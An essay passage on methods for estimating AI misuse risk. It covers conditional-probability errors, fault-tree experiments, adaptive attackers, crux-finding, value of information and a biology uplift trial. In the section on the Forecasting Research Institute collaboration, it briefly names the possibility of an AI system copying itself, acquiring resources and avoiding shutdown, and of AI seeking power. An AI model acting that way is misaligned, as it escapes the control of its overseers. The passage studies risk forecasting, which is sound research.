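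The same mistake can affect a misuse model. Suppose half of all criminal groups are skilled and have a 90% chance of completing each of three steps, while the other half have a 10% chance at each. Across all groups, the average success rate for each step is 50%, and multiplying the three rates gives 12.5%. The true rate of completing all three is 36.5%, because almost every group that does so is skilled. An expert who conditioned correctly would answer 50% for the first step, 82% for the second and 89% for the third. Asking for conditional probabilities therefore helps only if experts raise their later answers this much, which few people would do by intuition.

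Some people also hesitate to give high probabilities because they have learned that experts are overconfident. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* uses the example of prediction markets in late March 2016, which gave Trump about a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination. That implied roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention. Either estimate might have seemed reckless on its own. In SaferAI's ransomware baseline, an expert who capped every step at 70% would put an attempt's chance of success at 2.3% instead of 6.4%.

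Engineers have made a related mistake by treating safety systems as independent when a single event could disable them all. The reactor at Browns Ferry in Alabama had five emergency cooling systems, but their electrical cables ran close together, and in 1975 one fire damaged all five, as Slovic and colleagues recount. If each system had a 1% chance of failing and the failures were independent, all five would fail together once in ten billion cases. If there were also a one-in-10,000 chance of a fire that disabled all five, joint failure would be about a million times more likely. A model of an attack can go wrong in the same way if it treats the steps as independent when one AI system helps with all of them.

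### The fault-tree experiment

A chain also gives too low a total if it omits a route to the same harm. In theory, modellers can allow for omitted routes by adding an "other" category. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether people use that category properly.

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. The one in the study showed why a car might fail to start. One group of participants saw six branches plus "all other problems", and estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each would cause. Two other groups saw trees with three of the six branches removed. If these groups had noticed the missing causes, they would have moved those causes' share into "all other problems".

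| Share of starting failures | Full tree | First pruned tree | Second pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5% | removed | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | removed | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1% | removed | 7.3% |
| Other | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| What "other" should have been | – | 46.8% | 61.1% |

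Participants spread most of the missing share across the branches they could still see. In the first pruned tree, "other" should have grown by 39 percentage points but grew by only about six.

Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience made the same error. The answers of the 13 who saw the full tree imply that "other" should have been 44.1% in the first pruned tree, but the 16 who saw that tree put it at 21.5%. The mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "other", compared with 16% for laypeople, so expertise seems to have helped somewhat, though the groups were too small to be sure how much. Slovic and colleagues nevertheless describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as laypeople.

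The task forced the shares to add up to 100, so these results alone don't show that pruning lowers the estimated risk. A second study came closer to showing this, because people who saw a pruned tree also judged it less likely that a car would fail to start for any reason at all.

Psychologists have disagreed about why people underestimate causes left out of a fault tree. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People may fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. The third would be a particular problem for risk modellers, because experts would be less likely to look for gaps in a polished model from a respected organisation. Modellers can guard against all three by asking experts to list routes to the harm before showing them the model.

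### How a list of routes makes a risk look too large

Adding the missing routes can make the estimate too high. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a branch more importance when it was shown as two branches. Tversky and Koehler (1994) later proposed support theory as a general explanation of such effects. It holds that people judge a description of an event rather than the event itself, and that a more detailed description brings more supporting reasons to mind.

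In one of their experiments, participants estimated the probability that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause. The average answer was 58%, but when participants judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the answers added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the average was 32% for the whole category and 53% for the sum of its parts. The two sums add up to 126%, although the probabilities of all causes of death can't total more than 100%.

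Listing specific causes of death raised people's estimates for both natural and unnatural causes. According to the death rates in *Facts vs. Fears*, natural causes account for about 92% of deaths, so the higher estimates were more accurate for natural causes and less accurate for unnatural ones. Experts who give a higher estimate after seeing more routes may therefore have overlooked something before, or they may be responding only to how easy each route is to imagine.

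*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes an overestimate that can arise in models where any one of several events is enough. Suppose an attack has ten independent routes, each with a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 9.6%. If experts call each route 5% because 1% feels too dismissive, the estimate rises to 40%. In a chain of ten required steps, the same reluctance to give extreme answers makes the estimate too low. If the true chance is 95% at each step and experts say 85%, the estimate falls from 60% to 20%.

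Jenner applies this to surveys about catastrophic risk from AI. He expects many respondents to give probabilities near 50% or to ignore that each question assumes the earlier steps have happened, which would make the total too low in a survey built on a chain of required steps. He would expect a survey built on many alternative routes to give too high a total. If he is right, the result could depend partly on how the survey is structured.

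Most misuse models both multiply the probabilities of successive steps and combine alternative routes to an attack. Halstead and Righetti's worm model, for example, uses a product for each class of attacker and treats the classes as alternative sources of an attack. If experts avoid high probabilities, the products will be too low, while inflated estimates for unlikely attackers would raise the total. These errors might cancel, but there are no grounds for assuming that they do.

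### Attackers who choose their route

A deeper objection to fixed steps is that attackers choose what to do after looking at the defences. A committee of the US National Academies made this case in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), a review of the model the department completed in 2006. The model used an event tree, a diagram that branches at each stage of an attack, and experts supplied probabilities for the attackers' decisions as well as for technical events. The committee objected to treating those decisions like random failures. It recommended methods that represent terrorists as intelligent adversaries who observe American defences and pursue their own goals. It also advised against using the model to assess risk in its existing form.

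A simple example shows how much the objection can matter. Two routes each succeed 30% of the time, and half of the attackers use each. The table compares attackers who keep using their usual route with attackers who know the success rates and always take the better route.

| Average chance of success | Fixed habits | Best route |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 30% | 30% |
| Defenders cut route A to 10% | 20% | 30% |
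| Instead, AI raises route B to 60% | 45% | 60% |

In a model where attackers keep to their usual routes, the defence appears to prevent a third of successful attacks, but attackers who can switch routes would succeed just as often as before. The fixed model also understates the effect of AI by half, because half of the attackers still take the older route. A modeller who took attackers' habits from historical data could therefore both overrate a safeguard and underrate a new capability.

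Defenders of event trees have replied that the two approaches can work together. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, argue that no single method is likely to be enough for terrorism. Analysts can model the attacker's decision separately, for example with game theory, and use the result as a probability in the tree. Experts can also estimate the probability of each choice given a particular defence. But analysts then have to update the estimates whenever the defences change, which is easy to forget when working from a table of fixed probabilities.

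To model an attacker as perfectly rational, an analyst has to know what the attacker wants and what they believe about the defences, and both may be harder to estimate than past behaviour. Real attackers also often copy methods that have worked before or misjudge their own abilities, so actual results in the example would probably lie between the two columns. Calculating both columns gives a range and shows whether a decision depends on how quickly attackers adapt.

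An expert who gives a direct estimate still has to predict how attackers will respond. The expert can do so without a formula, which is the advantage SaferAI's critic had in mind, but other people then can't see whether the expert considered those responses. SaferAI's modellers agreed that the biggest drawback of their models was probably that they are fixed, but doubted that experts would predict attackers' responses better in their heads.

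### Asking for both

SaferAI would like to collect both kinds of estimate and use the direct ones to find which of its steps are unrealistic. It has not yet done so, mainly because experts' time is expensive. The ransomware elicitation alone took eight weeks and cost about $10,000, though adding a question about total damage to such a survey should cost little.

Each expert would first give a direct estimate in private and then estimate the steps. The modeller would multiply the expert's step estimates and show the expert the result alongside the direct estimate. The comparison is within one person's answers because a gap between two groups' medians could come from differences between the people. Asking for the direct estimate first keeps the listed steps from narrowing what the expert imagines, the way the pruned trees did, but the expert may then anchor on that first answer.

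Suppose an expert's steps imply a 6% chance of an attack, while the same expert's direct estimate is 15%. If both are right, and the missing routes are independent of the listed one, those routes must have a combined chance of

1 − (1 − 0.15) ÷ (1 − 0.06) ≈ 9.6%

If an expert's direct estimate is more than twice the product of their step estimates, the two together imply that attackers are more likely to succeed by some route outside the model than by the one in it. The modeller can ask the expert to name that route and, if they can, add it to the model. If they can't, the direct estimate may reflect a general feeling of alarm, or the step estimates may be too low because the expert didn't assume in each one that the earlier steps had succeeded.

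If the steps imply a higher probability than the direct estimate, such as 15% against 6%, the expert may expect defenders to respond in a way the model ignores, or may have given probabilities that were too high when asked about a long list of routes.

Some gaps between direct and stepwise estimates arise because the two aren't comparable, so the modeller has to make sure that both questions cover the same year, attackers and definition of harm, and that both totals are means or both are medians. The worm survey's estimates don't meet these conditions, because they differed in date and in their treatment of extreme losses. Righetti's bioterrorism review came closer to a fair comparison, but his reviewers saw the total their own parameters implied before giving an overall estimate. Seeing that total probably pulled their overall estimates towards it, so the remaining gaps are likely to understate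 how far they disagreed with the model.

Comparing the stepwise estimate with the direct one stops being useful if the modeller adjusts the steps until the two match, because the model then only reproduces the expert's first guess. To avoid this, the modeller can keep both original estimates and change the model only where an expert has given a reason that others can examine.

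## How is a crux found, and what does it add to the headline number?

Two experts can agree on today's risk and still disagree about how AI will change it. Suppose both estimate the chance that a particular group will attack this year as its capability times its willingness. Expert A thinks the group has high capability and low willingness, and Expert B thinks the reverse.

| | Capability | Willingness | Chance of an attack | Chance if AI raises capability to 90% |
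|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 80% | 5% | 4% | 4.5% |
| Expert B | 5% | 80% | 4% | 72% |

A's estimates imply a marginal risk from AI of 0.5 percentage points, and B's imply 68. Their new estimates average 38%, which neither of them believes. A reader who saw only the shared 4% would not have known about this disagreement. The worm survey's estimates for mid-level states followed a milder version of the same pattern.

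The headline number is still a useful place to start. In 80,000 Hours' *#200*, a podcast interview, the economist Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute says that policy debates about AI often assume the risk is big enough to matter, but that people rarely state their starting belief. A published estimate gives others something definite to dispute, but to make progress they then have to find out where the disagreement lies.

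### Why experts give different numbers

Experts may disagree because they read the question differently, have different evidence, hold different causal models or value outcomes differently. Research can settle only some of these disagreements.

If A counts a group as capable when it could hire outside specialists, and B counts only its own members' skills, they need a clearer definition rather than an experiment. Differences in definition can change an estimate a lot. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) summarizes a Forecasting Research Institute project that focused on human extinction. In a comment about that focus, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said he thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. He would therefore look much less worried in a survey about extinction than in one about extremely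 bad outcomes.

Differences in evidence should shrink when people share what they know. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those least concerned about catastrophic risk were also the least familiar with ideas from safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The link between familiarity and concern doesn't show that reading more would change anyone's mind, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. About 10% of the people Field contacted responded, so the sample is a poor guide to experts in general.

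People with the same evidence can still disagree about causal links, as the two groups in SaferAI's pilot did about how contest puzzles relate to real attacks. Experiments can settle some of these disagreements, but no experiment can measure how many people would want to release a pathogen.

People's values affect how they think we should respond to a probability, though they shouldn't affect the probability itself. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues quote a participant who thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. If everyone involved in a decision shared that view, finding out which probability was right wouldn't change the decision.

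An analyst can separate these sources of disagreement by removing them one at a time. The experts first agree on the wording and answer again, then share their evidence and answer once more. Any remaining gap between their estimates probably comes from their causal models, unless someone has let a preferred policy influence their estimate.

### Finding the parameter that matters

When two experts use the same formula, the simplest way to find a crux is to swap one parameter at a time. The analyst replaces one expert's value for a parameter with the other's, recalculates the total, then restores the original value before moving on to the next parameter.

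In the example, replacing A's figure for willingness with B's raises A's estimate for today from 4% to 64%. Replacing A's figure for capability instead lowers it to 0.25%. The experts disagree widely on both factors, but the differences cancel out in their estimates for today. In the AI scenario both put capability at 90%, so the gap between A's 4.5% and B's 72% comes entirely from willingness.

Swapping in both directions is worthwhile because starting from A's answers can give different cruxes than starting from B's. This can happen when a model adds up several kinds of attacker, because the effect of changing one parameter then depends on the values of the others. In a pure product, the same swap always changes the total by the same factor, whatever the other values are.

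The method also requires both people to accept the same formula. The online essay *all forecasting is conditional forecasting* suggests taking another person's decomposition of a problem and filling in one's own probabilities, but warns that people often disagree because they see the world differently. If B thinks that capability itself makes people willing, no single value for willingness will represent B's view, so the experts have to compare their formulas before they compare their numbers.

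Sensitivity analysis works with one set of estimates instead of two. The analyst moves each parameter from the low end of its range to the high end, keeps the others fixed, and records how much the total changes. Variance decomposition goes further and divides the uncertainty in the total among the parameters. For a product of independent parameters with lognormal distributions, the share due to parameter *i* is

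share of *i* = [ln(highᵢ ÷ lowᵢ)]² ÷ Σ [ln(highⱼ ÷ lowⱼ)]²

The next table applies this to the intervals quoted earlier for SaferAI's ransomware scenario with the AI of October 2025. For simplicity, it counts only recovery costs as damage.

| Parameter | 90% interval | High ÷ low | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 4 to 58 | 14.5 | 25% |
| Attempts per group per year | 71 to 588 | 8.3 | 16% |
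| Chance of success | 0.4% to 15% | 37.5 | 47% |
| Recovery cost | $280,000 to $1.8 million | 6.4 | 12% |

The formula implies that the top of the 90% interval for total damage is about 200 times the bottom. SaferAI's simulation gives the same ratio, so the simplification makes little difference here. Measuring the chance of success exactly would reduce the ratio to about 50, while measuring the recovery cost exactly would reduce it only to about 145.

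A parameter can cause a lot of uncertainty without experts disagreeing about it, because they may all be equally unsure. To separate disagreement from shared uncertainty, the analyst compares the variance between experts' best guesses with the variance within each expert's range. Suppose three experts give best guesses of 10%, 20% and 30%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. The variance between them is 67 and the variance within each is 100, so disagreement accounts for 40% of the total. More discussion might reduce that part, but reducing the other 60% would require new evidence.

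This method can also miss a disagreement if it is applied only to the total. A and B both say 4%, so the variance between their totals is zero, and an analyst who starts there will conclude that there is nothing to explain. On a logarithmic scale, however, each parameter has a variance of 1.92, and the covariance between them is −1.92. The variance of the total is therefore 1.92 + 1.92 − 2 × 1.92 = 0. An analyst who leaves out the covariance will report two large disagreements whose variances don't add up to the variance of the total.

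### Measuring how informative a question is

These methods identify the parameter behind a disagreement, but they don't show whether any available evidence would change people's estimates of it. The Forecasting Research Institute measures this with the value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to a question to change their estimate. A question is useful if its answer is uncertain and the person's estimate depends on it. A question about an event that would greatly change someone's estimate but almost certainly won't happen therefore has little value. Rosenberg and colleagues call such an event a "red flag" when it would greatly raise the estimated risk.

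To calculate the value, the researchers need three numbers from each person: their current estimate, the probability that the crux event happens, and their estimate if it does. The estimate if it doesn't happen follows from the other three, because the two possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, have to average out to the current one:

estimate if no = (current estimate − P(yes) × estimate if yes) ÷ (1 − P(yes))

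For example, someone might put a risk at 25% and think there is a 20% chance of an event that would lower their estimate to 6.2%. If the event doesn't happen, their estimate has to rise to 29.7%.

To compare questions, the institute divides each value by the maximum, which is the value of being told whether the catastrophe itself will happen. The result is the share of a person's uncertainty that the question is expected to remove. With entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, the calculation is

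H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

share removed = 1 − [P(yes) × H(estimate if yes) + P(no) × H(estimate if no)] ÷ H(current estimate)

For the person above, the share is about 5%. In a second example from Rosenberg and colleagues, a sceptic starts at 1% and sees a 20% chance of an event that would raise the estimate to 3.37%. If the event doesn't happen, the estimate falls to 0.41%. The estimate moves by less than three percentage points either way, but learning whether the event happens removes about 9% of the sceptic's uncertainty, because a tripling is a large change for someone who starts at 1%.

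A question can be informative for two people without bringing their estimates closer together, so the institute also calculates a value of discrimination, which measures how much the answer is expected to change the gap between them. A convergent crux is expected to narrow the gap, and a divergent crux to widen it. A trial of how much AI improves attackers' capability would be a divergent crux for A and B, who both start at 4% but would be 67.5 points apart after a strong result.

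### Working from the experts' reasons

Swapping and variance decomposition need numbers for every parameter, but experts' written reasons can reveal a crux that is missing from the model. An analyst can split each expert's explanation into premises, label each premise as a definition, fact, forecast, causal claim or value judgement, and look for the first point where two explanations conflict.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, automated this with three language models, two that analysed the text separately and a third that combined their results. The researchers applied the method to what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and 2026, then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments in pairs, including arguments by people who had never debated each other. A disagreement counted as a root if it didn't depend on another one. The next table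 shows the results for existential risk, with definitions making up the small remainder.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 29% | 40% |
| Forecast | 11% | 26% |
| Current fact | 39% | 19% |
| Value judgement | 17% | 11% |

The guests talked about current facts more than anything else, but disagreed about them only half as often as you would expect from how much they discussed them. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they differ on whether AI will become powerful gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and on whether people could recover from a failure. In the debate about AI companions, by contrast, three quarters of the apparently opposed pairs didn't contradict each other, often because the speakers were making claims about different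 things.

Podcast guests don't answer a fixed question, and 76% of their conclusions relied on at least one premise that the language models had to infer. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments. This supports the way the models broke up the arguments, but it is weaker evidence that they correctly judged where two speakers disagree. In an expert elicitation, the organisers can ask about a missing premise. They also collect a probability with each explanation, so they can check whether experts who share a premise give similar estimates.

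In double crux, a technique taught by the Center for Applied Rationality, the people who disagree search for the crux themselves. Each looks for a more specific claim that would change their mind about the main question if it turned out to be wrong. They compare claims until they find one that they disagree about and that would change either person's mind if they were wrong about it. Then they discuss that claim instead, and repeat the process if necessary. A and B might settle on the claim that most groups like this could already carry out the attack without AI. A believes it and B doesn't, and somebody could test it.

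The search fails if no single claim matters to both people. For example, one might be worried mainly because there are many attackers, while the other is unworried mainly because the attack is difficult. Answering one person's question might then leave the other's view unchanged. This is roughly what happened when the Forecasting Research Institute tried a similar approach on a larger scale.

### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

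The institute's earlier forecasting tournament found a large gap between specialists and superforecasters on the risk of human extinction from AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely moved either side, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Some readers suspected that the two sides had not engaged closely enough with each other.

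In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagree. They recruited 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants who worked on AI safety or knew a lot about AI. The two groups examined whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. That question covers much more than misuse, but the methods for finding cruxes are the same.

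The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated in an online forum and, every two weeks, had a one-to-one call with someone from the other side. On each call, they summarised each other's views and then looked for events by 2030 that would change their estimates. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned 33 of the most promising into precise questions, and participants spent about ten minutes answering each one. Four of these questions went on to a longer round, where participants had about an hour for each.

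The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Even that fall had little to do with the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to how policymakers and the public had responded to AI risk that spring, shortly after GPT-4's release.

The best convergent crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Sceptics said they would take the risk more seriously after a real demonstration, while concerned participants would be somewhat reassured if years passed without one. For a typical pair from opposite sides, the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5,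 or by about 5%.

Most of the other strong questions mattered mainly to one side. Concerned participants would learn most from progress in making AI systems follow human intentions, while sceptics would learn most from the development of lethal technologies or from AI systems harmfully seeking power. The economic effects of AI over the next few years, a common topic in public debate, were a weak crux. One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Following peers may be sensible if they respond to good evidence, but the question doesn't identify that evidence.

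### Why one question could not close the gap

The 5% result partly follows from arithmetic. People with consistent beliefs can't expect new evidence to move their estimate in a particular direction, because they would already have moved it. If two such people agree on how likely a crux event is, they should expect the gap between their estimates to stay the same on average, unless one outcome would reverse which of them is more worried. A crux can therefore be expected to narrow the gap only if they disagree about how likely the event is.

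Suppose a concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and thinks there is an even chance that testers will find a dangerous capability. Their estimate would rise to 35% if testers found one and fall to 15% if they didn't. A sceptic puts the risk at 0.1% and the chance of a discovery at 10%. The sceptic's estimate would rise to 1% after a discovery and fall to practically zero without one. The gap between them is now 24.9 percentage points, and it would become 34 after a discovery or 15 without one. The expected gap is 24.5 points using the concerned participant's probability of a discovery, which is almost no change, and 16.9 using the sceptic's. Each side expects the evidence to support its own view, so the sceptic mostly expects the concerned participant to lower their estimate.

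The sceptics' low estimates limit how far they can expect to move. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't coherently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it above 1%. The questions also had to resolve by 2030, while the catastrophe could happen at any time until 2100. The researchers asked about each event separately, so they don't know how much people would change their estimates if several of them happened. Twenty questions that each close 5% of a gap wouldn't necessarily close all of it, because related events provide much of the same information.

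When the researchers broadened the question to cover the next thousand years and include very low human wellbeing and the loss of half the population, the median probabilities were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. So the two groups differed greatly on timing but much less on whether AI would eventually do serious harm, which neither the original headline numbers nor the best near-term crux had shown.

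Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap comes from broader differences in outlook. Poor understanding doesn't seem to explain it, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from what has often happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived. Assumptions this general would take a lot of evidence to change.

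Adversarial collaborations in other fields also tend to produce partial agreement. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in them, found that about 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned the conditions under which each side's theory held, which can be more useful than deciding which side was right.

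Cruxes about misuse may work better than the institute's 5% figure suggests, because modellers usually estimate next year's risk and can break it into parameters that an experiment could measure within months. The figure is therefore weak evidence about how much a good uplift study would change estimates of cyberattack risk. Disagreements about what attackers want are more like those in the institute's project, and may be just as hard to resolve.

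### Asking for better questions

The cruxes may have been weak because the participants didn't think of the best questions. In *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), the institute tested a more systematic way of finding cruxes. A conditional tree is a diagram of events, each of which makes a final outcome more or less likely. In the paper's illustration, vaccination halves a person's chance of infection, and later exposure to the disease multiplies it by 3.5.

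The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then named events, usually for three successive dates, that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change their estimate. They also said how far each event would change it. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions. The researchers turned the interviews into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how each possible answer would change their own views.

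The researchers compared 13 interview questions with 10 of the most popular AI questions on two public forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than every platform question. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions.

| Question | Share of maximum value of information |
|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffective | 6.34% |
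| AI systems deprive many people of basic rights or access to services | 3.55% |
| Extinction-level pathogens become feasible | 1.37% |
| Best question from the forecasting platforms | 0.28% |

The method finds better questions, but even the best one would remove only about 6% of a typical rater's uncertainty. That question amounts to asking whether a disaster has already happened, so it is of little use to someone deciding how to prevent one. The pathogen question is closer to what a misuse modeller needs because it is about a condition for an attack rather than the attack itself.

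The scores are also rough. All eight raters were relatively sceptical, and they spent a minute or less on some forecasts about very unlikely events. When the starting estimate is far below 1%, a small error in a conditional forecast can greatly change the score. McCaslin and colleagues also consider the full process too laborious for most topics, and suggest writing only one or two questions per interview. A misuse modeller could do that by adding one sentence to an existing survey, asking each expert what finding would most change their estimate and how likely they think that finding is.

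### Ranking 24 risks without a causal model

By contrast, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk, ranging from false information to AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. The survey was a three-round Delphi study held in late 2025. For each risk, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm by 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something intangible such as democracy.

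Experts' average estimate of the probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming companies and governments continued as they were. With practical, affordable measures against the risks, the average estimate stayed above 10% for five, including weapons and cyberattacks, and above 5% for all 24. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for "dangerous capabilities".

Such a survey can compare discrimination, job losses and bioweapons on one scale, whereas doing so with risk models would take dozens of separate ones. The experts surveyed also assigned most of the responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and regarded users and the public as the most vulnerable. A government deciding which risks to study first could reasonably start from such a survey.

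The survey is much less useful for deciding what to do about any one risk, because it has no model of how the harm comes about. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have imagined different causal pathways to the same level of harm, or concentrated on one type of harm. For example, two experts could both put the risk from weapons and cyberattacks at 15%, one thinking of a pandemic that kills a million people and the other of a computer worm that costs $100 billion. They would have different attackers, victims and safeguards in mind.

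The probabilities can't be combined into an overall probability either, because the categories overlap. If the risks were independent, and 18 of them each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 while the other six had 5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 89%. But Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system helping to make a bioweapon could plausibly belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", so one event could be counted twice. They describe their percentages as summaries of what the experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

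The experts also gave written reasons, and the study's data are public. Other researchers could use the reasons for one category to sort the experts by the pathway they had in mind, then compare the estimates within each pathway. This would show whether the average hides separate groups, as it did in SaferAI's pilot, without questioning 272 people again.

### Decisions that depend on a crux

A crux is useful to a decision-maker only if resolving it could change the decision. Suppose the attack that A and B disagree about would cost $100 million. A safeguard that stops AI from raising the group's capability would save $0.5 million a year if A is right and $68 million a year if B is right. A government that finds them equally credible expects to save about $34 million a year, so it wouldn't pay $40 million a year for the safeguard, but it would if it learned that B was right.

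Suppose a study could show which expert is right before the government decides whether to buy the safeguard. If B were right, the government would buy it and come out $28 million ahead. If A were right, the government would keep its money. If each is equally likely to be right, the study is worth up to $14 million. A study that gave the right answer only 80% of the time would be worth about $7 million. But if the safeguard cost just $400,000, it would be worth buying whichever expert was right, so the study would be worth nothing, even though A and B would disagree as much as before.

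Knowing the crux also helps researchers choose a study. A and B disagree about both the group's willingness and what it can do without AI, and a trial can test only the second. If most people with similar skills succeed at a harmless version of the task without help, A's account looks more plausible, because the rarity of past attacks would then suggest that such groups are mostly unwilling. This inference works only if the 4% comes from a record of past attacks. If B got the 4% by multiplying two guesses, B could accept the trial's result, keep willingness at 80% and raise the estimate for today to 64%.

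The disagreement about willingness also affects where to set a capability threshold. If a regulator will accept at most a 10% chance of an attack per year, B's estimate implies that the regulator would act once the group's capability reaches 12.5%. A's estimate implies no threshold, because even a fully capable group would have only a 5% chance of attacking. Setting a threshold on capability alone therefore requires an assumption about willingness, even if it is unstated. In the bioterrorism and worm models, these assumptions are about how many people would attempt an attack and which groups would want to.

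Current rules include risk modelling but leave much of the method open. Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, commit to modelling how systemic risks could arise and estimating the probability and severity of the harm. The estimates may be quantitative or qualitative, so a company can use a risk matrix with labels such as "high" instead of a probability distribution. Signatories also commit to defining levels of risk by what their AI systems can do, and they may add risk estimates to those definitions.

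The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also sets its thresholds by capability. An AI system reaches the "High" level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could create unprecedented ones. These definitions don't require the company to say how many people would use those routes. A company could use these definitions and still publish its assumptions about the number of attackers and their willingness to attack. Outside experts could then substitute their own values and see whether the threshold should move.

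## Have the experts' estimates held up as evidence arrived?

AI systems passed some important tests years earlier than experts expected. Experts also expected AI to help laboratory novices much more than it did in the only large trial so far. No one knows yet whether their estimates of the risk itself were right, and most of those estimates may never have an outcome to be compared with.

Researchers can check a predicted date or experimental result within a few years, but catastrophes are too rare for them to check estimates of the yearly risk that quickly. It would take almost 250 years without a human-caused epidemic for the record to favour an estimate of 0.3% a year over one of 1.5% by 20 to 1.

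A conditional estimate can't be checked if its condition isn't met. Experts in the worm survey estimated how likely a $10 billion worm would be in 2026 if a study at the end of 2025 found that AI enabled many lone hackers to write elite exploits. No such study appeared. The baseline estimates can't be checked either, because they assumed no further progress in AI, and AI has since progressed.

### The Active Site trial

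The best check on the biological estimates comes from a trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience. Active Site randomly gave 77 of them access to AI systems and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone.

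Participants worked in an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received goals but no instructions. The AI group could use the leading systems of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The staff who assessed the work didn't know which group it came from.

The main measure was whether a person completed three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production) that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people (5.2%) in the AI group did so, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

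The AI group did somewhat better on partial measures. In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked.

Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong's team also ran an unplanned analysis that pooled results from all five tasks. The analysis estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, the value for no effect, but the analysis gave an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all.

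A risk modeller shouldn't apply the 1.42 once for each of the three core tasks. That would imply an almost threefold gain, but the same analysis estimated only a 1.32-fold gain for the whole core sequence.

### What the trial can and cannot rule out

The trial is strong evidence against a high success rate for novices using AI under these conditions. If their true success rate had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million.

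It is also evidence against a large gain in percentage points. A standard calculation from the published counts gives a 95% interval for AI's effect of about −10 to +7 points. Righetti's AI scenario for bioterrorism assumes a gain of ten points, just outside that range. It describes science graduates in a three-month trial, so the comparison is only approximate.

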